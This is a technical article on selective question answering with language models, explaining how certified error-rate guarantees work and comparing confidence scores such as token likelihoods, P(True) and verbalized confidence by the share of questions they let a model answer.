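# Which language-model confidence scores answer the most questions at a certified error rate

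## What a certified error target promises, and where the score comes in

In selective question answering, a language model answers some questions and declines the rest. The model drafts an answer to every question, and the system gives each draft a confidence score. It releases the answer only if the score clears a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and the user sees "I don't know" or the question goes to a person or a more expensive model. This is useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Statisticians have studied the same arrangement for classifiers since at least 1970 under the name "reject option". *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to neural networks and supplied much of the vocabulary now used for language models.

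A confidence score can come from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, from how often repeated attempts agree, from asking the model how sure it is, or from a second model trained to spot mistakes. Only the order in which the score ranks the answers matters here. For example, doubling every score and the threshold leaves the same questions answered.

Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system answers 300 of 500 questions, 15 of them wrongly, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 5%. (In conformal prediction, "coverage" instead means the chance that a set of candidate answers contains the true one.) With a useful score, raising the threshold lowers both numbers, so the operator has to choose where to set it.

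A threshold adjusted until it just meets the target error rate on a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers, often exceeds that target on new questions. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested this method on simulated detectors with 200 calibration examples and a 5% target. The true error rate among accepted cases exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on the detector's base error rate. The method tends to select thresholds whose error rate on the calibration set is low partly by chance, so the error rate tends to be higher on new data.

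A certificate is a provable guarantee about the error rate. The operator picks an error target α and a failure probability δ, and the procedure returns a threshold on the confidence score. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the selective risk (the error rate on the questions the model answers) is at most α. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this guarantee, which assumes nothing about how the model works inside.

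The probability in the guarantee is over the random draw of the calibration set. If a thousand teams each drew their own calibration set and followed the same procedure with α and δ both at 5%, on average at most 50 of them would end up with a system that errs on more than 5% of its answers. A team can't tell from the procedure whether it is one of them. The guarantee covers the average error over everything the system answers, not any single answer or type of question. A team that finds no acceptable threshold abstains on every question, which also satisfies the guarantee.

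Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment illustrates how many inputs a system can answer under a certified error target when its score is good. They took an image classifier that was right about 93.5% of the time, set a 1% error target with δ at 0.1%, and calibrated on roughly 5,000 images. The resulting system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

### The exact binomial test, step by step

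The simplest certificate covers one threshold, which the operator fixes before looking at any calibration label. The operator runs the model on the calibration questions, discards those that score below the threshold, and counts the accepted answers, n, and the wrong answers among them, e.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, explain why those two counts are enough. Every calibration question is either declined, accepted and answered correctly, or accepted and answered wrongly. The questions are drawn independently, and each has the same probability of a given outcome. Among the n accepted questions, each answer is wrong with probability R, the true selective risk at this threshold, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with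 probability R.

The test then supposes the worst, that R is α or higher, and works out how surprising so few errors would be:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ e)

The threshold passes if p is at most δ. If R is actually above α, errors are more common than in the formula, so the threshold passes with probability at most δ. This holds for every n, so it also holds when the number of calibration answers that clear the threshold is random.

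If α = 5%, δ = 5% and 300 calibration answers clear the threshold, a true error rate of 5% would produce 15 errors on average. The probability of eight or fewer errors would be about 0.034, which is below δ, so a threshold with 8 errors passes. The probability of nine or fewer would be about 0.065, so a threshold with 9 errors fails. The observed error rate must therefore be at most 2.7%, roughly half the target, to certify 5%. This gap is due to the finite sample, and it can be large. A threshold whose true selective risk is 3%, well inside the target, fails this test more often than it passes.

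Running the same calculation backwards gives the largest error rate that the data do not rule out, called the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. For 8 errors in 300 it is about 4.8%, and for 9 errors about 5.2%. Cruder bounds can be much looser. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that ignores the fact that errors are rare, gives 9.7% for the same 8 errors. Zhou and Wang's closed form for the case of no errors gives a requirement of 59 accepted answers for the exact test at these settings, and 600 for Hoeffding's. The choice of bound can therefore change coverage, as the choice of score can, so a comparison of scores has to use the same bound throughout.

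An operator who tries many thresholds, or many scores, has to demand a smaller p from each.

### Why a random score is valid too

The argument does not depend on how good the score is. It uses the score only to sort calibration questions into accepted and declined by a fixed rule. Geifman and El-Yaniv say they assume nothing about the score, and Angelopoulos and colleagues say the same about the model behind it.

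Suppose the score is a random number and the model gets 20% of questions wrong. Accepting answers at random leaves the error rate at 20%, however high the threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of selective prediction for identifying molecules, uses this flat line as its baseline for a useless score. With 300 accepted answers, we would expect about 60 errors, but the test allows only 8, so the system ends up answering nothing and meets the error target only because it gives no answers. On a model that gets only 1% of questions wrong, a system with a random score would usually pass the test while answering every question, but it would also usually pass with no score at all.

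Weak scores in real use behave much like the random one. Zhou and Wang applied the certificates to detectors of faulty machine sounds. Half of the cases were bad, and the detectors' scores ranked a random good case above a random bad one at most 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For error targets up to 20%, the certified rules abstained on almost everything. The uncertified rule answered some cases but exceeded its target in 20% to 68% of splits across the sound data.

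The choice of score does not affect whether the certified guarantee holds, but for a given model and calibration set it almost entirely determines how many questions the model answers. The natural measure of a score is therefore the coverage it reaches at a fixed error target under a fixed certificate.

### What has to be true for the promise to hold

The calibration questions must be drawn independently from the same source as the questions the system will later receive. Papers often assume only "exchangeability", a weaker condition under which the order of the data carries no information. Dong and Shinnou also assume exchangeability, but their binomial step relies on independence, and exchangeable data need not be independent.

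Independence can easily fail. To certify answers to competition mathematics problems, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew 2,326 answers from five models that had all attempted the same 500 problems. Models tend to get the same hard problems wrong, so five answers to one problem carry less information than five answers to separate problems. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, check the realised error rate on held-out answers, and recompute their risk bounds counting each problem once, which widens the bounds.

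A change in the mix of questions does more damage. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases that differed in difficulty. When calibration and test data both contained all six groups, the certified rules exceeded their target in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the rules exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials, where at most 10% was allowed. With real detectors of AI-generated images and a 20% target, the exact bound never failed when the test set included at most one of the three image generators that were hardest to detect, and it always failed when the test set included all three.

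Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that after a mild shift in the mix of question groups, a single global threshold exceeded the error budget in at least one group in up to 47% of trials. Some of these violations are not failures of the certificate, which does not cover groups individually. That distinction matters little to an operator whose users mostly ask the hard kind of question.

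The score, too, must be fixed before anyone uses the calibration labels. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, assume a score trained independently of the calibration data, and then note that validity does not depend on which score it is. Without that independence, the test can pass a useless score. If a classifier memorises the calibration labels and its output is used as the score, every accepted calibration answer will be correct, p will be tiny, and the test will pass however the classifier does on new questions. Tuning a prompt or picking a layer of the network on the same labels biases the count in the same direction, but by less. A trained score therefore needs separate labelled data.

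An answer counts as wrong if whatever produced the calibration labels would mark it wrong. If a lenient checker produced the labels, the certificate bounds the error rate as measured by that checker.

### Which error rate, and how often

Some certificates instead bound marginal risk, the share of all questions that the system answers incorrectly. Marginal risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so it never exceeds selective risk. A system that answers 60% of questions and gives a wrong answer to 5% of all questions has a selective risk of 5/60, or 8.3%. A system that answers only 5% of questions and gets them all wrong still meets a 5% marginal target. Bai and Jin suggest marginal risk when total harm has to stay within a fixed limit, and selective risk when each released answer has to be trustworthy, which is usually what someone reading the answers needs.

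Certificates also differ in what they average over. The promise described so far holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration draws. The other common kind holds on average over both calibration draws and future questions. Suppose half of all calibration sets led to a threshold with 2% risk and the other half to one with 8%. The average risk is 5%, so an average promise at 5% holds, but a high-probability promise at 5% fails for half of the calibration sets.

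The best-known average guarantee comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). For abstention, its rule takes the lowest threshold at which w + 1 ≤ α(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions and w is the number answered wrongly. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule at α = 10% to a system that turns questions into database queries, and counts each abstention as zero loss.

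The proof needs a loss that never rises as the system declines more questions. Marginal risk meets this requirement because declining another question can remove a wrong answer but cannot add one. Selective risk can rise, because declining a question that the model would have answered correctly leaves the same number of errors among fewer answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property their rule can miss its target by almost any amount.

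A later line of work aims to control selective risk on average in a different way. It adds 1 − α for each wrong answer given, subtracts α for each right one, and requires the expected total to be zero or less. The original version used the most permissive threshold whose calibration total looked low enough. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with independent data where that rule exceeds the target. Its correction starts from a threshold with a safety margin proved on separate data and allows only a limited step beyond it.

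The three kinds of promise ask for very different evidence. Take 500 calibration questions, 300 of which clear a given threshold, and a target of 5%:

| What stays under 5% | In what sense | Errors allowed among the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, exact binomial test | In at least 95% of calibration draws | 8 |
| Selective risk, original expected-total rule | On average, though the proof has the gap just described | 14 |
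| Marginal risk, conformal risk control | On average | 24 |

The same model with the same score could easily pass the last row and fail the first. Its coverage would then be 60% in one paper and far lower in another. Coverage figures are comparable only if they use the same α, the same δ and the same kind of promise.

A method's name doesn't reliably indicate which promise a paper makes. Salem and colleagues use "conformal risk control" for a procedure built on the Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives a high-probability promise about selective risk, while Liu and colleagues use the same term for the average promise about marginal risk.

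## What in a score decides how many questions get answered

Once an operator has fixed the error target, the failure probability and the type of guarantee, the share of questions answered depends on how often the model is right and how well the score separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The model's accuracy limits that share, even with a perfect score.

### The ceiling set by the model's accuracy

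Let π be the share of questions the model would get right if it answered all of them. Suppose the system answers a share c of the questions with a selective risk of at most α. At least (1 − α)c of all questions then receive a correct answer. The model has correct drafts for only a share π, so (1 − α)c can't exceed π, and

c ≤ min(1, π/(1 − α))

If 70% of a model's answers are right (π = 70%) and the target error rate is 5% (α = 5%), the model can answer at most 0.70/0.95, or 73.7%, of the questions. Lee and colleagues credit this formula to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the reject option. About 96% of their mathematics answers were right, and they put the ceiling for those at 97.2% with a target error rate of 1.5%.

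Some papers state the same limit as a minimum abstention rate. If μ = 1 − π is the base error, the share of questions the model gets wrong when it answers everything, that minimum is 1 − π/(1 − α) = (μ − α)/(1 − α). A model with a 30% base error must decline at least 0.25/0.95, or 26.3%, of questions to meet a 5% target, so it can answer at most the same 73.7%.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, computed this floor for six open-weight language models on eight datasets. On TriviaQA, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got 55% wrong, so at a 10% target any system built on it must decline at least half the questions. The 72-billion-parameter version got 27% wrong, which lowers the floor to 18.9%. Switching to the larger model therefore raises the maximum share of questions answered from 50% to 81%, which no change of score could do. The calculation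 needs only correctness labels on a random sample of drafts, so an operator can run it before choosing a score. With 1,000 labels and a 10% target, Kotte's error margin on the floor is about four percentage points.

In the 70% example, a system with a perfect score would reach the ceiling by releasing all the correct answers, which gives 70% coverage, and then adding wrong answers until they made up 5% of what it released. The last 3.7 points of coverage would be entirely errors. Under a marginal-risk guarantee, the ceiling rises to π + α, or 75%, because the system may answer up to 5% of all questions incorrectly.

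The finite calibration set reduces coverage only slightly for a perfect score, but much more for imperfect scores. If 350 of 500 calibration answers are right, a threshold fixed in advance that accepts all 350 right answers and 11 wrong ones passes the exact test at δ = 5% (p is about 0.049), giving a coverage of 72.2%.

### Why rescaling a score changes nothing

Applying a strictly increasing function g, such as doubling, to both the scores and the threshold λ doesn't change which questions get answered, because a score s is at least λ exactly when g(s) is at least g(λ). So the binomial test has the same counts and gives the same certificate.

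A lot of work on confidence aims at calibration, the property that, for example, about 80% of the answers scored 80% are correct. Calibration makes a score easier to read, but it doesn't determine coverage, the share of questions answered. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a score of 70% on every question is perfectly calibrated but allows no answers at a 5% error target. A score that puts all of that model's answers between 0.98 and 0.99 is badly calibrated, but it gives the highest possible coverage if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

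Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on synthetic data and on vision and language benchmarks. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, improved calibration but not ranking. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether calibration helps abstention. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the effect to whether the calibration method changes the ranking.

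Temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by top probability, because its effect on the top probability depends on how the rest is spread among the other answers. Suppose one question has a top answer at 50% and fifty others at 1% each, and another has two answers at 55% and 45%. The second question ranks higher. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which raises the top answers to 98% and 60%, so the first question then ranks higher.

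Larger changes to the ranking of answers require information beyond the score itself. Suppose answers scored 0.9 are right 95% of the time on geography and 60% of the time on law. A correction that also uses the subject can move the geography answers up the ranking. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, only calibrators that use features of the input improved the ranking meaningfully.

### The order that gives the most coverage

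The ideal score ranks answers by their true probability of being correct. Chow's 1970 rule already used this ranking. It assigns a loss to abstaining and answers only when the expected loss from a wrong answer is lower. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same ranking is best when the operator instead caps selective risk, the average error among answered questions. The rule that answers the most questions accepts answers from most to least likely to be correct until their average error reaches the cap. If many answers share the borderline probability, it accepts a random fraction of them.

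The cut-off on each answer's chance of error lies at or above the target error rate, often far above it. Suppose the model errs 1% of the time on half the questions, 10% on a quarter and 90% on the remaining quarter. An operator who reads a 5% target as "answer only if the chance of error is below 5%" covers half the questions, with a selective risk of 1%. Adding the 10% group raises coverage to 75% and selective risk to only 4%. Maximizing coverage at the 5% target means also releasing a few of the answers that are 90% likely to be wrong, which raises coverage to 75.9% and selective risk to 5%. Few operators would want those last answers, and Chow's rule would decline them under any sensible penalty for abstaining.

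The ceiling for this model is 78.4%, and even the ideal ranking falls short of it because the score doesn't distinguish the wrong tenth of the 10% group from the rest. "True probability" here depends on the information used to compute the score. A factual answer is already right or wrong, and a checker with an encyclopedia could in principle find out which, but a score computed from token probabilities uses less information. Kotte shows that the best rule using only a given score ranks answers by their average error at each score value. If a raw score gives its highest values to short, glib answers that are often wrong, a map learned on separate labels can move those answers down and raise coverage. The rescaling argument doesn't apply to that map because it isn't increasing.

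Kotte splits the unavoidable abstention into three parts: a floor set by the base error, a gap caused by the spread of the losses, and a gap caused by imperfect ordering. The spread matters only when answers can earn partial credit. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is an average loss of 25%, the floor is one third, but even a perfect ordering has to decline half the questions because many of the declined answers are only partly wrong. When answers are marked simply right or wrong, this gap is zero, and all abstention above the floor comes from imperfect ordering. No score can avoid some of that abstention. Rabanser and Papernot measure the effect of ambiguous questions and noisy labels separately, and they found that it can account for much of the ordering gap.

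Kotte's own results make sense only with this split. At a 10% error target, none of the tested scores certified a threshold on TriviaQA at any of the four Qwen2.5 sizes. Kotte argues that the ratio of base error to target decides how hard certification is, rather than the bound or the score. But the abstention floors ran from 50% down to 18.9%, so with a perfect score the models could have answered between half and four fifths of the questions. The floor explains why the systems had to decline some questions, but the ordering and the test procedure have to account for why they declined the rest. For the largest model, Kotte tried only two scores, both built from token likelihoods.

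### Reading coverage off the ROC curve

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) shows how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. For each threshold it plots the true-positive rate t, the share of correct answers that clear the threshold, against the false-positive rate f, the share of wrong answers that clear it. The system answers a share πt + (1 − π)f of all questions, and (1 − π)f of all questions get a wrong answer. The threshold meets the target when

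(1 − π)f ≤ α(πt + (1 − π)f)

Collecting the terms in f gives the condition

t/f ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α)/(πα)

On the plot, the right-hand side is the slope of a straight line through the origin. Thresholds whose points lie on or above the line meet the target, and the operator wants the one that answers the most questions. At π = 70% and α = 5%, the slope is 0.285/0.035, or 8.14, so correct answers must clear the threshold at more than eight times the rate of wrong ones. At the same α, the slope is 2.11 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 19 for one that is right half the time.

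The usual summary of an ROC curve is the area under it, AUROC, which equals the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. Two different scores can have the same AUROC. Suppose that, on the same 70%-accurate model, score A has a threshold that accepts 5% of the wrong answers and 50% of the correct ones (0.05, 0.5), and score B has one that accepts 25% of the wrong answers and 70% of the correct ones (0.25, 0.7). If straight lines join each point (f, t) to (0, 0) and (1, 1), the area under the curve is (1 + t − f)/2, which is 0.725 for both scores.

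Score A's ratio is 10 at its corner. The threshold can be loosened to move a little way along the second line, to the point (0.062, 0.506), before the ratio falls to 8.14. At that point the model answers 37.3% of the questions. Score B's ratio never exceeds 2.8, so at least 13.3% of its accepted answers are wrong at every threshold, and the model can't answer any questions using it.

With unlimited calibration data, coverage at other targets would be:

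| Error target | Ratio required | Score A | Score B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.14 | 37.3% | 0% | 73.7% |
| 10% | 3.86 | 42.7% | 0% | 77.8% |
| 15% | 2.43 | 49.8% | 59.2% | 82.4% |
| 20% | 1.71 | 59.8% | 68.5% | 87.5% |

Which score answers more questions depends on the target error rate. Score B answers none until the target reaches 13.3%, where it answers 56.5%, and it stays ahead of the other score at higher targets. The better score also depends on the model's accuracy. If both curves kept their shape on a model that was right 90% of the time, score B would be ahead even at a 5% target, with about 70% coverage compared with 60%.

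Scores with the same AUROC can therefore give very different coverage. At π = 70% and α = 5%, a score with an AUROC of 0.725 can give anywhere from 0% to about 59% coverage, depending on the shape of its ROC curve. AUROC also doesn't depend on π, so it can't be used to compare coverage across models. A score with a perfect AUROC of 1 on a model that is right half the time gives at most 52.6% coverage at a 5% target, less than score B gives on the 90% model.

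Areas under risk-coverage curves have a related problem. Franc and colleagues point out that such an area is the average selective risk when someone picks the coverage level uniformly at random, which an operator with a fixed error target doesn't do. Rabanser and Papernot add that these areas favour accurate models, and that a higher AUROC does not necessarily mean a better area. For an operator with an error target, the useful number on a risk-coverage curve is the largest coverage at which the risk is still under the target.

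Calibrating on a finite sample widens the differences between scores further. Suppose an operator calibrates score A on 500 questions with the threshold at its corner. About 182 answers clear the threshold, and their true error rate is 4.1%. The exact test at α = δ = 5% allows 4 errors among 182 answers, but 7 or 8 are expected, so the threshold passes only about one time in eight. The perfect score kept nearly all its coverage with the same 500 questions because its first 350 answers contained almost no errors. A score needs a part of its ranking where the error rate is well below the target and there are enough answers to pass the test.

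### Ties and errors at the top of the ranking

Many confidence scores take only a few distinct values. A score that counts how many of ten repeated samples agree with the answer has at most eleven values, and all the answers with full agreement tie for first place. A threshold accepts all of a tied block or none of it. If the top block's error rate is above α, a threshold that accepts only that block fails, and lower thresholds usually add worse answers, so coverage is usually zero. Accepting a random part of the block doesn't help, because it has the same error rate on average as the whole block.

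This can happen to a score with a high AUROC. A checker that outputs only pass or fail, and passes every correct answer and 13% of the wrong ones, would have an AUROC of 0.935. On the 70% model it would pass 73.9% of the answers, and 5.3% of those would be wrong. The system would then answer nothing at a 5% target and everything the checker passed at a 5.5% target. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples differ in meaning, can produce a similar block of tied scores because it is zero whenever all the samples agree, even on a wrong answer.

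Ties further down the ranking reduce coverage less. Suppose the target error rate is 5%, the top block holds 40% of the questions and errs 3% of the time, and the next block holds 20% and errs 12% of the time. Together they err 6% of the time, so a plain threshold stops at 40% coverage. Accepting a random 57% of the second block would raise coverage to 51.4% at a 5% error rate. Franc and colleagues' optimal rule uses this kind of randomised acceptance, and the certificate allows it as long as the random draw ignores the labels. Breaking the ties with a second score would do better than chance if that score carries any real information about which answers are correct.

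A score with many distinct values avoids large blocks of tied answers, but it can still rank wrong answers near the top. Lee and colleagues' mean log-probability score gave nearly every answer its own value and certified nothing at any target. The first few dozen answers matter most because the test has little data there. At α = δ = 5%, the exact test needs 59 accepted answers if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong, and 124 if two are wrong.

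Some procedures make the top of the ranking matter even more. Kotte's starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration answers, tests it, moves down, and stops at the first failure. This order lets every threshold use the full failure probability δ, but an unlucky error near the top ends the search even if lower thresholds would have passed, as Kotte acknowledges. The search can also end because the first threshold accepts too few answers. With α = δ = 10%, the version of Kotte's test based on Hoeffding's inequality can't pass with fewer than 150 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct. A finely graded score whose first threshold accepts 30 answers therefore fails at once, while a coarse score whose top block holds 200 correct answers and no errors passes. Some of the empty results in Kotte's comparison may reflect this starting rule more than the quality of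 the scores. An operator who uses such a scan should start it at a threshold that accepts enough answers to pass.

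## Scores from a single answer: token likelihoods and the model's own confidence

The confidence scores that take the least computation use only the answer the system is about to give. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. An operator can combine these probabilities into a score without running the model again. The operator can also ask the model about its answer, either by prompting it to judge whether the answer is correct and using the probability it gives to "True", or by having it state its confidence as a number.

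Several recent experiments compare these scores on labelled test questions, but none of the coverage figures in this section is certified. The experimenters chose the threshold and measured the error rate on the same questions, and in Zhou and Wang's simulations this practice often exceeded the target error rate. The figures show how well a score ranks answers, but a certificate computed on the same data would usually allow less coverage.

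### Adding up or averaging token probabilities

Suppose the model answers question q with L tokens, t₁ to t_L. It gives each token a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens before it. The summed log-probability is

s_sum = log p(t₁ | q) + log p(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log p(t_L | q, t₁, …, t_(L−1))

and the averaged log-probability is s_avg = s_sum / L. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into the product of the token probabilities, which is the probability of this exact answer. It turns the average into their geometric mean. Perplexity, another common measure, is exp(−s_avg), so ranking answers from low to high perplexity gives the same order as ranking them from high to low average.

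The sum and the average of token log-likelihoods can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Six tokens with probability 0.9 each have a product of 0.53 and a mean of 0.9, while two tokens with probability 0.8 each have a product of 0.64 and a mean of 0.8. The sum therefore ranks the shorter answer first, and the average ranks the longer one first. If every answer has the same number of tokens, the two scores give the same ranking, so the choice between them matters less for an operator who forces answers into a fixed short format.

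Each score misranks some answers. The sum penalises length, so a 50-token sentence at 0.98 per token, with a product of 0.36, ranks below a one-word guess at 0.4. The average can hide a doubtful token among safe ones. An answer with nine filler tokens at 0.99 and a date at 0.3 has a geometric mean of 0.88, so it ranks above a one-word answer at 0.85, although the date is the only part that could be wrong. The lowest token probability in the answer avoids that mistake, but it depends on a single token, which may be an unusual choice of word rather than a doubtful fact.

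All of these scores measure how likely the wording is. If a model puts most of its probability on one fact but spreads it over ten phrasings, each phrasing may have a low probability.

### Likelihood when the answer is one of several options

In a multiple-choice test, the model's probabilities for the rival options are also available. The usual score computes s for every option, converts the values into shares that add up to one, and takes the largest:

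confidence = max over i of exp(s_i) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

This score, the maximum option probability, can use summed or averaged log-probabilities for s, and the choice again changes the order of the questions. Suppose question A has two ten-token options with summed log-probabilities of −5 and −10, and question B has two one-token options at −1 and −2. With sums, the confidence is 0.99 on A and 0.73 on B. With averages, A's values become −0.5 and −1, so its confidence drops to 0.62, while B stays at 0.73 and now ranks higher. Averaging shrinks the gaps between the scores of long options, which makes the model look less sure on long-answer questions.

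In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared the summed and averaged versions on five small open models, using science questions that need some reasoning (ARC-Challenge) and questions that target common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The summed version had the higher AUROC in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set. With Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the AUROC was 0.753 for sums and 0.555 for averages. At a 10% error rate, sums covered 33.4% of the questions and averages 0.9%.

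Some of that gap comes from better answers, because each version picks the option it scores highest. At 80% coverage, 76.5% of the answers picked by sums were right, so sums picked the right answer on at least 61.2% of all questions. Averages did so on 60.2%. A system using sums can therefore give slightly more correct answers, regardless of how well either score ranks them.

Summed likelihood does much worse on free-form answers, where there are no rival options to normalize against. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled four answers to each TruthfulQA question from Google's PaLM-2 and used each score to choose one. The chosen answers had an AUROC of 0.398 with summed likelihood, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.501 with averaged likelihood. Ren and colleagues point to models' known tendency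 to give long sentences too little probability. Normalizing across the options removes much of that effect in a multiple-choice test, where the options to one question are often of similar length.

### Likelihood on code

Programs are a hard case for likelihood because correctness depends on what the whole program does, while the model assigns probabilities token by token. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two programs for the same task that received similar confidence. One compares every pair of elements in a list and passes its tests, while the other compares only neighbours and fails.

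Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked programs from four open code models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, by mean token probability and measured how many of the top-ranked programs passed. On MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory programming tasks, CodeLlama's pass rate rose from 46.0% over all programs to 65.8% in the top tenth, and Qwen2.5-Coder's rose from 65.9% to 80.0% in the top quarter. The ranking barely helped DeepSeek-Coder. OpenCoder had the highest overall pass rate, 71.2%, but the rate was 71.1% in its top tenth and 67.4% in its top quarter.

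Even the successful scores leave error rates well above a low target. Of the 38 programs in CodeLlama's top-scoring tenth, 13 (34%) fail. An operator who wants at most 10% errors could not use any of these cut-offs, with or without a certificate.

More elaborate scores also did a poor job of separating correct programs from wrong ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang computed 17 scores from the generated code, including entropy, disagreement between samples and the verdict of a judge model. On MBPP+ and HumanEval+, a similar set of 164 tasks, the best AUROC for each pairing of model and benchmark was between 0.598 and 0.696, and the best score varied between pairings. Looking only at the least confident tenth of each program's tokens was no more informative. On MBPP+, the confidence of those tokens averaged 0.550 in OpenCoder's correct programs and 0.542 in its wrong ones.

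The ranking can also change when a developer updates the model. The base version of DeepSeek-Coder gave its failing programs slightly higher confidence than its passing ones, with an AUROC of 0.439, but instruction tuning raised the AUROC to 0.565. For OpenCoder, instruction tuning raised the average confidence in failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92 but left the AUROC near 0.51. A score that works for one version of a model may therefore be a poor choice for the next, and the operator needs to recalibrate the threshold in any case.

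### P(True): asking the model to mark its answer

P(True) replaces the probability of the wording with the probability of a verdict. The operator shows the model the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct, with True or False as the only allowed replies. The model doesn't need to write anything. The operator reads the probabilities of the next token and computes

P(True) = T / (T + F)

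where T is the total probability of the tokens that mean "True", such as versions with a leading space or in capitals, and F is the same total for "False". Kadavath and colleagues introduced the name in 2022. Other authors use "self-verification" or "self-evaluation" for close variants, sometimes with Yes and No. The length of the answer no longer enters the formula, and a correct answer doesn't lose points for unusual phrasing. The cost is one more pass through the model.

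In Ren and colleagues' 2023 experiment on TruthfulQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.738 with PaLM-2, compared with 0.501 for averaged likelihood. With OpenAI's GPT-3 it reached only 0.485, so asking that model whether its answers were correct gave no useful ranking. Showing the model its other sampled answers next to the one it was grading lowered the AUROC to 0.688 for PaLM-2 and raised it slightly to 0.514 for GPT-3.

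Phalod's 2026 experiment asks whether the extra pass is worth it when likelihood is already available. Each model chose an option by averaged likelihood, and then marked its own choice as true or false. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the answer depends on the questions:

| Questions | Score | AUROC | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Averaged likelihood | 0.555 | 2.6% | 0.9% |
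| ARC-Challenge | Summed likelihood | 0.753 | 67.9% | 33.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | P(True) | 0.886 | 66.6% | 46.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Averaged likelihood | 0.593 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood | 0.742 | 35.1% | 11.8% |
| TruthfulQA | P(True) | 0.667 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) reached 46.3% uncertified coverage at 10% error, compared with 0.9% for averaged likelihood. The maximum possible coverage at that target is 66.9% for a model that gets 60.2% of questions right. But averaged likelihood is a weak baseline. Compared with summed likelihood, P(True) has about 13 points more coverage at a 10% error target and about one point less at 20%.

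On TruthfulQA, P(True) was almost useless at both error rates, even though its AUROC was better than that of averaged likelihood. Summed likelihood answered 11.8% of the questions at 10% error. Phalod offers the interpretation that a model can detect an error in its reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood. This fits the design of the questions, because a model that has learned a misconception will tend to give it as an answer and then mark it true.

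Smaller models benefited less from P(True). On ARC-Challenge, Microsoft's Phi-2 had a higher AUROC with P(True) than with summed likelihood (0.759 against 0.693), but it covered fewer questions at 20% error (31.7% against 41.2%). Among the Qwen models, increasing the size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the AUROC of P(True) on the same benchmark from 0.765 to 0.886, while the AUROC of averaged likelihood stayed at about 0.56.

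The wording of the verification prompt mattered on TruthfulQA but hardly at all on ARC-Challenge. Phalod compared a plain prompt with one that framed the task as an audit. On ARC-Challenge, the two prompts' AUROCs differed by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.620 with the audit prompt and 0.548 with the plain one. An operator who picks a prompt by its results needs to use labels outside the calibration set.

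P(True) can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Challenge, the average gap between P(True) and actual accuracy was 0.27, compared with 0.12 for averaged likelihood, but coverage doesn't depend on this gap.

One weakness of Phalod's comparison is that P(True) scored the answers that averaged likelihood chose, while summed likelihood ranked its own answers, which were somewhat better on ARC-Challenge. Choosing answers by summed likelihood and ranking them by P(True) might beat both, but Phalod didn't test this.

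### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence needs no access to probabilities, because the model writes its confidence as text. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) asked for an answer and a score between 0 and 1 in a single reply. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) opened a new session, listed the claims from an earlier reply, and asked for one to three sentences of reasoning on each claim before a score from 0 to 100. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked for a confidence score with the answer and told the model it would get one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer, and 0.4 for "I don't know".

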